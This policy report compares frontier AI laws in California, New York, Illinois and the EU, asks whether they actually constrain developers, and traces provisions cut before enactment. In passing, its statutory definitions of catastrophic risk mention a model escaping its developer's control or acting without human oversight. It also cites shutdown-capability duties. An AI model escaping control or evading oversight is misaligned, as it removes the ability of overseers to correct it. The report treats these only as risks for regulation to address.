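# How Far Enacted AI Laws Constrain Frontier Developers

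## Frontier AI developers and the laws that cover them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois enacted laws directed at this small group of firms. Supporters and critics disagree about how much the laws change what the firms do.

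Lawmakers wrote these laws with very large harms in mind. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Anthropic restricted the release of a model named Mythos in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The American statutes call dangers on this scale "catastrophic risk." California's definition, which New York and Illinois follow closely, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the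 control of its developer or user. European law also covers harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Frontier models and training compute

A law about "the most capable models" needs a way to identify them, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute. Training is the calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. Third Way, a US think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

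The figure counts total operations, not operations per second. A data centre sustaining 10^19 operations per second would pass 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months. Above 10^25, the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model (one usable for many different tasks) as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The three American laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

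Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply. Developers may learn to get more capability from less compute, and a fixed threshold would then miss models it should cover. The European Commission can respond by designating individual models below the threshold. California has a slower process, in which a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2027 and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them.

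The American laws also apply a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has some light duties. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train a frontier model and avoid most of the requirements.

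### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of what these laws demand takes the form of two kinds of document, and developers were producing both before any statute mentioned them.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risk. It lists the dangers the company tracks and sets a threshold for each, which is the level of capability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. It also describes how the company tests for that capability, which safeguards it applies if a model crosses the threshold, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who in the company decides on release. For biological weapons, a framework might set the threshold at giving a novice substantial practical help, require a set of tests before each launch, and call for stronger filters and tighter security if the tests show that a model has reached the threshold. SB 53 calls such a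 document a "frontier AI framework".

A system card, or model card, is a document about a single model that the developer publishes at release. It describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's risk tests and their results, and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with similar content for each new frontier model, and developers can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card.

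The developer writes both the framework and the system card. It also chooses the thresholds, so it has a large say in what counts as dangerous. Readers can use a system card to check whether a company did what its framework promised, at least as far as the company reports it, but the card gives them little help in judging whether the promise was adequate.

### Voluntary promises before legislation

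The first commitments AI developers made were not legally binding. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

The more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed ten months later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS counts 20 signatories, which agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS places the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares, and no authority could penalise a company that broke its commitments. Still, the promise to hold back a dangerous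 model is stronger than anything SB 53 requires a developer to include in its framework.

Much of the content of these promises then became law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned an expert study, which appeared as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its principle was "trust but verify", which meant leaving developers room to design their own safety practices and finding ways to check them. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, grew out of that report. In a press release, the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said it was meant to level the playing field and make the industry more accountable by codifying commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

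The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and the federal government still relies mainly on companies' promises. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release, and a federal testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress still lacked consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

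### The instruments as of December 2026

New York and Illinois followed California within a year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, explains that the Illinois statute mostly tracks the other two but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

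The European rules, by contrast, require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also notify the Commission, and assess and mitigate the risk. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, would spend that year helping providers comply, particularly those that had joined the voluntary code of practice. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They include the power to order a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict or recall a model. Most of the relevant providers have signed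 the code, according to a second Commission page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Kind of duty | Start date | Enforcer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General | AGORA |
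| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for filings and fees | Davis Polk |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Attorney General | Levi and colleagues |
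| EU AI Act, general-purpose model duties | All providers of such models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk, with a marker at 10^25 operations | Document the model; for systemic risk, also assess and mitigate | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Providers that choose to sign | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Alongside the Act's duties, from 2 August 2025 | None of its own; the AI Office supervises the duties behind it | European Commission |

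In December 2026, a frontier developer is subject to one American frontier AI statute, California's SB 53, and to the EU AI Act. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect within weeks. The Illinois audit, the only outside check that any of the three state laws requires, is more than a year away.

### The claim that these laws change little

Critics argue that frontier developers would do roughly the same things without these laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument about California's law. The advocacy group points out that SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework but doesn't require any particular level of safety in it. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A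 company that has made a serious commitment can drop it by publishing a revised policy. And if a developer finds that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself does not require the developer to reduce that risk.

The statute's wording supports most of this. It lists ten topics on which a large developer must describe its approach but sets no minimum standard for any of them. However, a developer must comply with its own framework while it is in effect, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The advocacy group accepts this but argues that the state has no systematic way to detect violations, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

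The leading developers' existing practices strengthen this argument. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature says that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. A Brookings explainer likewise says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. If so, a leading developer could comply by continuing its current practices and doing some extra paperwork. But the legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, which critics tend to leave out. The law could therefore require changes from less careful companies even if it has no effect on the most careful one.

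Official and academic assessments both describe SB 53 as limited. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called its approach "very light-touch" while considering the bill. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the enacted law against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. Felix Moses wrote *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (November 2026) to work out his own next steps in the field, and concluded that nothing yet sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Even Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough," according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

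The claim is harder to extend to Europe, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to mitigate systemic risks, and the AI Office can order them to do so. Critics therefore have to argue from how the Act is applied in practice. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and most of the relevant providers work through a code that they joined voluntarily. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the job. That is evidence of a weak enforcer, whereas the critics of California's rules object to their content.

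### Disclosure as a deliberate first stage

Defenders of these laws accept much of this description but draw a different conclusion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The report sees SB 53 as a way out because the law makes the companies that hold most of the technical knowledge disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, which later legislators can build on. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says it should not be the final chapter.

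In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey also argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Newsom was open about the limits of SB 53, but his signing statement described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied its structure, and Illinois added an audit requirement.

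Some of the policy's defenders helped design it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, also co-led the California study behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. These ties are no reason to dismiss the argument, but readers should know about them.

The two camps disagree about whether government can already check what companies say. Ziosi and her co-authors write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation say that SB 53 has no verification mechanism, and they quote the same California study's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The enacted text supports the critics, since it gives California's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of risk assessments but no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

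On other points, critics of SB 53 are mostly talking about what developers do now, while its defenders are talking about what legislators will know and enact later. The law could therefore prove a sensible first stage even if no leading developer has yet changed a decision because of it.

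## What makes a law a binding constraint

Whether a law such as SB 53 binds a developer depends partly on what "binding" means. Legally, a duty binds a company once a legislature has enacted it. In practice, it binds if some authority enforces it. Critics of the frontier AI laws usually apply a stronger test, which is whether the company acts differently because of the duty.

A law can be legally in force without being enforceable, and it can be enforced without changing behaviour. During their first year, the EU's duties for general-purpose models were legally binding, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A strictly enforced speed limit changes nothing if nobody wants to drive that fast, and a rarely enforced one may still slow people down. Since the dispute is about behaviour, the useful definition of a binding constraint is a rule that makes a developer act differently than it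 would have without the rule.

### Slack constraints

The definition is close to how economists use the term. Suppose a road has a speed limit of 120 km/h and nobody on it wants to drive faster than 100. The fastest driver has a margin of 20 km/h, which economists call slack, so the limit has no effect. The government could abolish it or lower it to 110 without changing the traffic. But a visitor who would like to drive at 140 and keeps to 120 has no slack, so the limit constrains that driver. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a rule binds without saying whom it binds.

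Drivers and companies can break a law, unlike the constraint in a textbook problem, so obeying a rule and being affected by it are different things. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance, which is conformity between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal limits on ozone, but its days of violation fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and Raustiala gives the Clean Air Act some of the credit.

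A good compliance record is, by itself, little proof that a law constrains behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school orchestra. A district cuts rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely sign ones they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SB 53 gives developers a similar choice, because each one writes the framework it must then follow.

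Nobody can observe how people would have behaved without a rule, so how much it constrains them has to be estimated. A natural experiment occasionally helps. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. The old limit had apparently been binding for only a few drivers. No such experiment exists yet for frontier AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the EU, Californian and South Korean rules would affect companies' practices.

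### The five-part test

It is still possible to work out whether a law could change a given developer's behaviour, by asking five questions about it:

1. Coverage: does the law apply to this developer and this model?
2. Content: does it demand anything that the developer would not do anyway?
3. Timing: does the duty apply yet?
4. Detection: would anyone notice a breach?
5. Sanction: would a breach cost the developer more than it saves?

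If the answer to any one of these questions is no, the law may not change a company's behaviour. For example, a heavy fine doesn't affect a company outside the law's scope, and a demanding standard has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company meets it.

A law may not cover all of a developer's models, even if the developer is well above the compute and revenue thresholds. Some rules apply only when a company deploys a system or places it on the market, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether these rules cover models used only inside the company. Violations involving such models are also harder to detect, because regulators have no reliable independent way to find out which internal systems exist or what they can do.

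Companies can wait to comply with a legal duty that has not yet taken effect, though some prepare early. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, concluded that EU policy was having minimal effect on corporate transparency because penalties were not yet enforceable and the code of practice had appeared midway through the scoring.

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, shows how weak penalties alone can keep a law from being a binding constraint. It covers the main developers and requires information many of them would rather keep private, and anyone can see if a disclosure is missing. But disclosure may invite lawsuits over copyright or privacy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that penalties under California's unfair competition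 law go up to $2,500 per violation, and argues that a developer may rationally prefer that risk to the larger liability from disclosing. Withholding the information could cost less unless a court counted a very large number of violations.

The content and sanction questions are connected because a more demanding rule gives companies more reason to break it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each gain by cheating on a treaty to cut tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement and who blamed breaches on ambiguous texts and limited capacity. Downs and colleagues accept the good compliance record but attribute it to undemanding treaties. If they are right,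 light enforcement may be enough to make a developer publish a document, but that would be very weak evidence that the same enforcement could make it hold back a profitable model.

### Kinds of rule

The answer to the content question depends heavily on the kind of rule. The simplest kind is a transparency duty, which requires a company to publish or report something but sets no level of safety. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify such duties by their purpose. Disclosure is itself the goal if lawmakers want an informed public, but it is a basic way of regulating management if they want managers to notice and reduce the harm their company causes.

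A duty to have a plan, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, goes further. The state requires a company to identify its risks, choose its own measures against them, monitor the results and correct problems. Since 1996, for example, US meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards at each stage of production and find the points where they can control them. The plants set a limit for each point, keep records and decide what to do if they exceed the limit. The government does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read it and the records and take their own samples.

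Coglianese and Lazer compare planning duties with two older kinds of regulation. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works well if companies are similar and their methods stay stable, or a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, which works well if the regulator can measure it cheaply. Neither works well when companies differ, methods change and results are hard to measure. In that situation companies know more than the regulator, and a planning duty makes them use what they know, but they have no particular motive to use it for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer therefore add the condition that the regulator must be able to make companies take the public goal seriously and carry out their plans. Otherwise companies will probably neglect the costly parts, and the plan may have little to do with daily practice.

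Frontier AI fits the description well because nobody can measure a model's contribution to the risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney, and training methods change within months. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) therefore recommends management-based rules for AI, which can be stricter or looser. Lawmakers could tighten them by adding outside audits, giving regulators access to a company's documentation, or requiring official approval of the company's plan where a system has a bad record.

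These design choices matter more than a law's label. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. But companies need not carry out the plans, and the public cannot read them. SB 53 is stronger on both points, since a large developer must publish its framework and follow it. It is weaker than the meat rules because it creates no inspection body to read a developer's records or test its models.

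A substantive standard sets what a company or model must achieve or must not do, which takes part of the decision away from the developer. It can be broad ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") or narrow (a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities). In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, because they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles. They expect the rules to become more specific over time. SB 53 gives developers the flexibility in this proposal, but it neither requires them to meet a broad principle nor subjects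 them to close supervision. The EU AI Act is closer to the proposal because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risk and gives the AI Office power to intervene.

Narrow standards suit problems a regulator understands well. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a chatbot that must refer a user to a crisis line when asked for help with self-harm. A standard can also require something engineers cannot yet deliver, such as a reliable watermark in AI-written text. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that legislators who ignore whether compliance is feasible may produce "window dressing" or worse.

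Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission before it may train or release a model. This helps with detection, because the developer has to come forward, and with sanction, because the state can make a launch unlawful by refusing permission, without a lawsuit. But licensing requires much more of the state. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team as the Guha article, says a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or pre-market testing, which could take years to set up. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford the process. The US government currently has no plan for such a regime. According to the Hoover Institution, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary model sharing expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

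A prohibition suits an act that lawmakers can define in advance and never want to allow. If they define it badly, companies can obey the ban and still cause the harm. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable, which would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postal code.

### Hard cases

A duty to publish a safety framework requires nothing new, at least for now, of a company that already publishes one. The same duty may therefore bind some companies and not others. Lawfare contrasts Anthropic, which was already publishing detailed risk documentation when SB 53 passed, with xAI, whose safety testing had been criticized as opaque. A duty can also become binding as circumstances change. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many pollution treaties because their factories had stopped, and Raustiala expected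 breaches once production recovered. Similarly, a developer that publishes willingly today may want to stop when a test result embarrasses it, and the duty would then begin to bind. SB 53 only partly protects against this, since the developer may still weaken its framework.

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the Commission can count adherence to the code in a company's favour when it assesses compliance with the Act, which may affect the size of a fine. The five questions therefore apply to the Act and the code together, and the answer can differ between lines of the code. A measure that helps a signatory meet a duty under the Act is backed by the Act's sanctions. The code also encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation, but the Act doesn't require this, so a company can ignore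 that line without breaking the law.

It is harder to tell whether a mild rule is binding when a company obeys it only because it fears a stricter one. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* describes a related situation, in which firms give up the short-term gains of evasion because they expect to face the same enforcer again. One test is to ask what the company would do if the mild rule were repealed but the threat remained. If it would behave the same way, the threat is the constraint. If it would do less, because it had relied on the rule to judge how much would satisfy legislators, the rule contributes something. Either way, the effect probably lasts only as long as the company believes the threat.

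### Whether the test favours prohibitions

Any loss that follows from a rule counts as a sanction here, whoever imposes it, so these questions are not biased towards bans and licences over disclosure, which works indirectly, through people outside government. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* makes the case for disclosure by analogy with US securities law, which requires listed companies to report material risks in regular filings that investors, auditors and banks then use. A developer that expects to pay more for capital after an unflattering report has a reason to reduce the risk before it reports. AB 2013 also suggests that disclosure can hurt developers, since they would have little reason to withhold facts about their training data if disclosure had no consequences in court.

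Insurers can have a similar effect by raising premiums or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors insurance over newer market-based schemes because it is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that insurers, along with funders, cloud providers and customers, make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. But it concedes that this will bind only willing companies, and that durable oversight of the most powerful systems needs a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

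Employees also put pressure on developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. Staff can organise such a statement without a disclosure law, so SB 53's contribution to this pressure is limited to whistleblower protections and a published framework against which employees can compare what they see at work.

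Disclosure can therefore pass the test if the published facts are specific enough to act on and reach someone who can penalize the developer. A prohibition can fail the test, as the AI Act's ban on social scoring by governments does for a developer with no interest in building such a system. The test leaves out the other purpose of disclosure that Coglianese and Lazer identify, informing the public, which a law can achieve without changing what a developer does.

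## Binding provisions removed before bills became law

California, New York and Illinois each considered stronger rules for frontier developers than the ones they enacted. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers and governors dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, a duty to be able to shut models down, fines that rose with the cost of training and, in California and New York, yearly independent audits. Most of these would have been more likely to change a developer's behaviour than the duties that became law. A few provisions, however, became stricter before enactment.

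### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before passing it in late August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The shutdown duty would have covered training runs and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

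The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

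Several of the duties required "reasonable care", the standard that courts use in negligence cases. To apply it, a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer with weak safeguards might therefore have lost a case even if it had fully followed its own protocol. SB 53 has no such external standard.

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted documents. The Attorney General could have requested the full audit report. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market price of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the limits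 would have been $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it at the end of September 2024. It is hard to know whether the lobbying decided the outcome, since a veto message contains only the governor's public reasons.

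Those reasons appear at length in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress.

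The first two objections also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test, so its main duties don't cover small, specialised models either, and it doesn't distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses. His demand for evidence explains the change better. A legislature can require companies to publish their safety practices without knowing which practices work, but a court that enforces a duty of reasonable care has to judge which ones do.

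### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 never contained SB 1047's ban, duty of care, shutdown requirement or new state board. It began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill in July 2025, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in other states had also shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

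On 16 July, before the bill was weakened, Wiener accepted amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that made it stricter. The most important would have required a yearly independent audit, starting in 2030, of whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have reported any passage of the protocol that was too vague to check. In its analysis, the committee compared a system without outside verification to letting students grade their own exams, and said the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow. It also wrongly cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, since New York's legislators had removed the audit requirement from that bill before passing it.

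The law that Newsom signed in September has no audit duty. A comparison of the July draft with the signed text, which AGORA reproduces, turns up several other changes:

- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send summaries to the state instead.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation.
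- The definition of a critical safety incident shrank. In July it included any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The signed law counts these events only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also dropped a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

The July draft allowed penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, but only $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no such risk. The signed law caps all penalties at $1 million per violation, which is lower for the worst offences and much higher for ordinary ones. The signed law also explicitly requires a developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the July draft only required it to "implement" one.

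Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. In July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were among its opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Industry pressure is therefore a likely cause of the cuts as a whole, but this evidence doesn't link any one organisation to the removal of the audit requirement.

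### The RAISE Act before and after signature

New York's bill lost provisions twice. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025 as the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It required yearly independent audits, included its own whistleblower protections, and set penalties of up to 5 percent of a developer's total training compute costs, rising to 15 percent for later violations. The version the Senate passed on 12 June contained none of these. Gounardes (2025) compared the remaining safeguards to seatbelts and airbags, which was fair because the bill still set a safety standard.

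The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm. It prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk, and it counted a company's own use of the model outside development and testing as deployment. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction. The law would have taken effect 90 days after signature.

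Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would pass a second bill to amend it. This second bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, lets a governor negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the resulting amendment, repealed and replaced the whole article. The new article dropped the ban on risky deployment and the separate duty to have appropriate safeguards. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction.

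The amendments also changed which developers the law covers. The passed bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, regardless of revenue, while the amended law uses California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments delayed the start date from 19 March 2026 to 1 January 2027. Summaries of the law may describe the earlier version. For example, AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* still lists the prohibition on dangerous deployments, which the amendments removed.

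In exchange, New York gained a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, add reporting requirements, and fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The office can learn a good deal about a dangerous model this way, but the article gives it no power to stop a company from releasing one.

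The amended text does not show who asked for the changes. Hochul had the leverage, since the legislature had already passed the stronger version, and the outcome was close to California's law. Industry lobbyists wanted the same kind of alignment in Illinois the following spring, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

### Illinois keeps its audit

The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

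The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets rules for the yearly audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

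The audit is a real check on whether a company follows its own framework, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact it. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the whole document.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards or certification. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, told Capitol News Illinois that he was comfortable keeping the requirement because specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. Legislators postponed the audit and framework duties from 2027 to 2028, added a statement that the law gives private citizens no right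 to sue, and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

A bigger loss came earlier, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen dropped her Senate version of Didech's House Bill 4705 in favour of SB 315, which the main interest groups had negotiated. HB 4705 would also have required child protection plans for chatbots and reports of safety incidents involving children. Anthropic supported that bill too, according to an earlier Capitol News Illinois article. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) struck out two sentences on modified models. One had expressly excluded the original developer from responsibility as the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated person created,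 so keeping it may have helped developers more than removing it.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Disclose whether it exists | No | No | No | No |
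| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Financial threshold for the main duties | $100 million to train the model | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $100 million total compute spending | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
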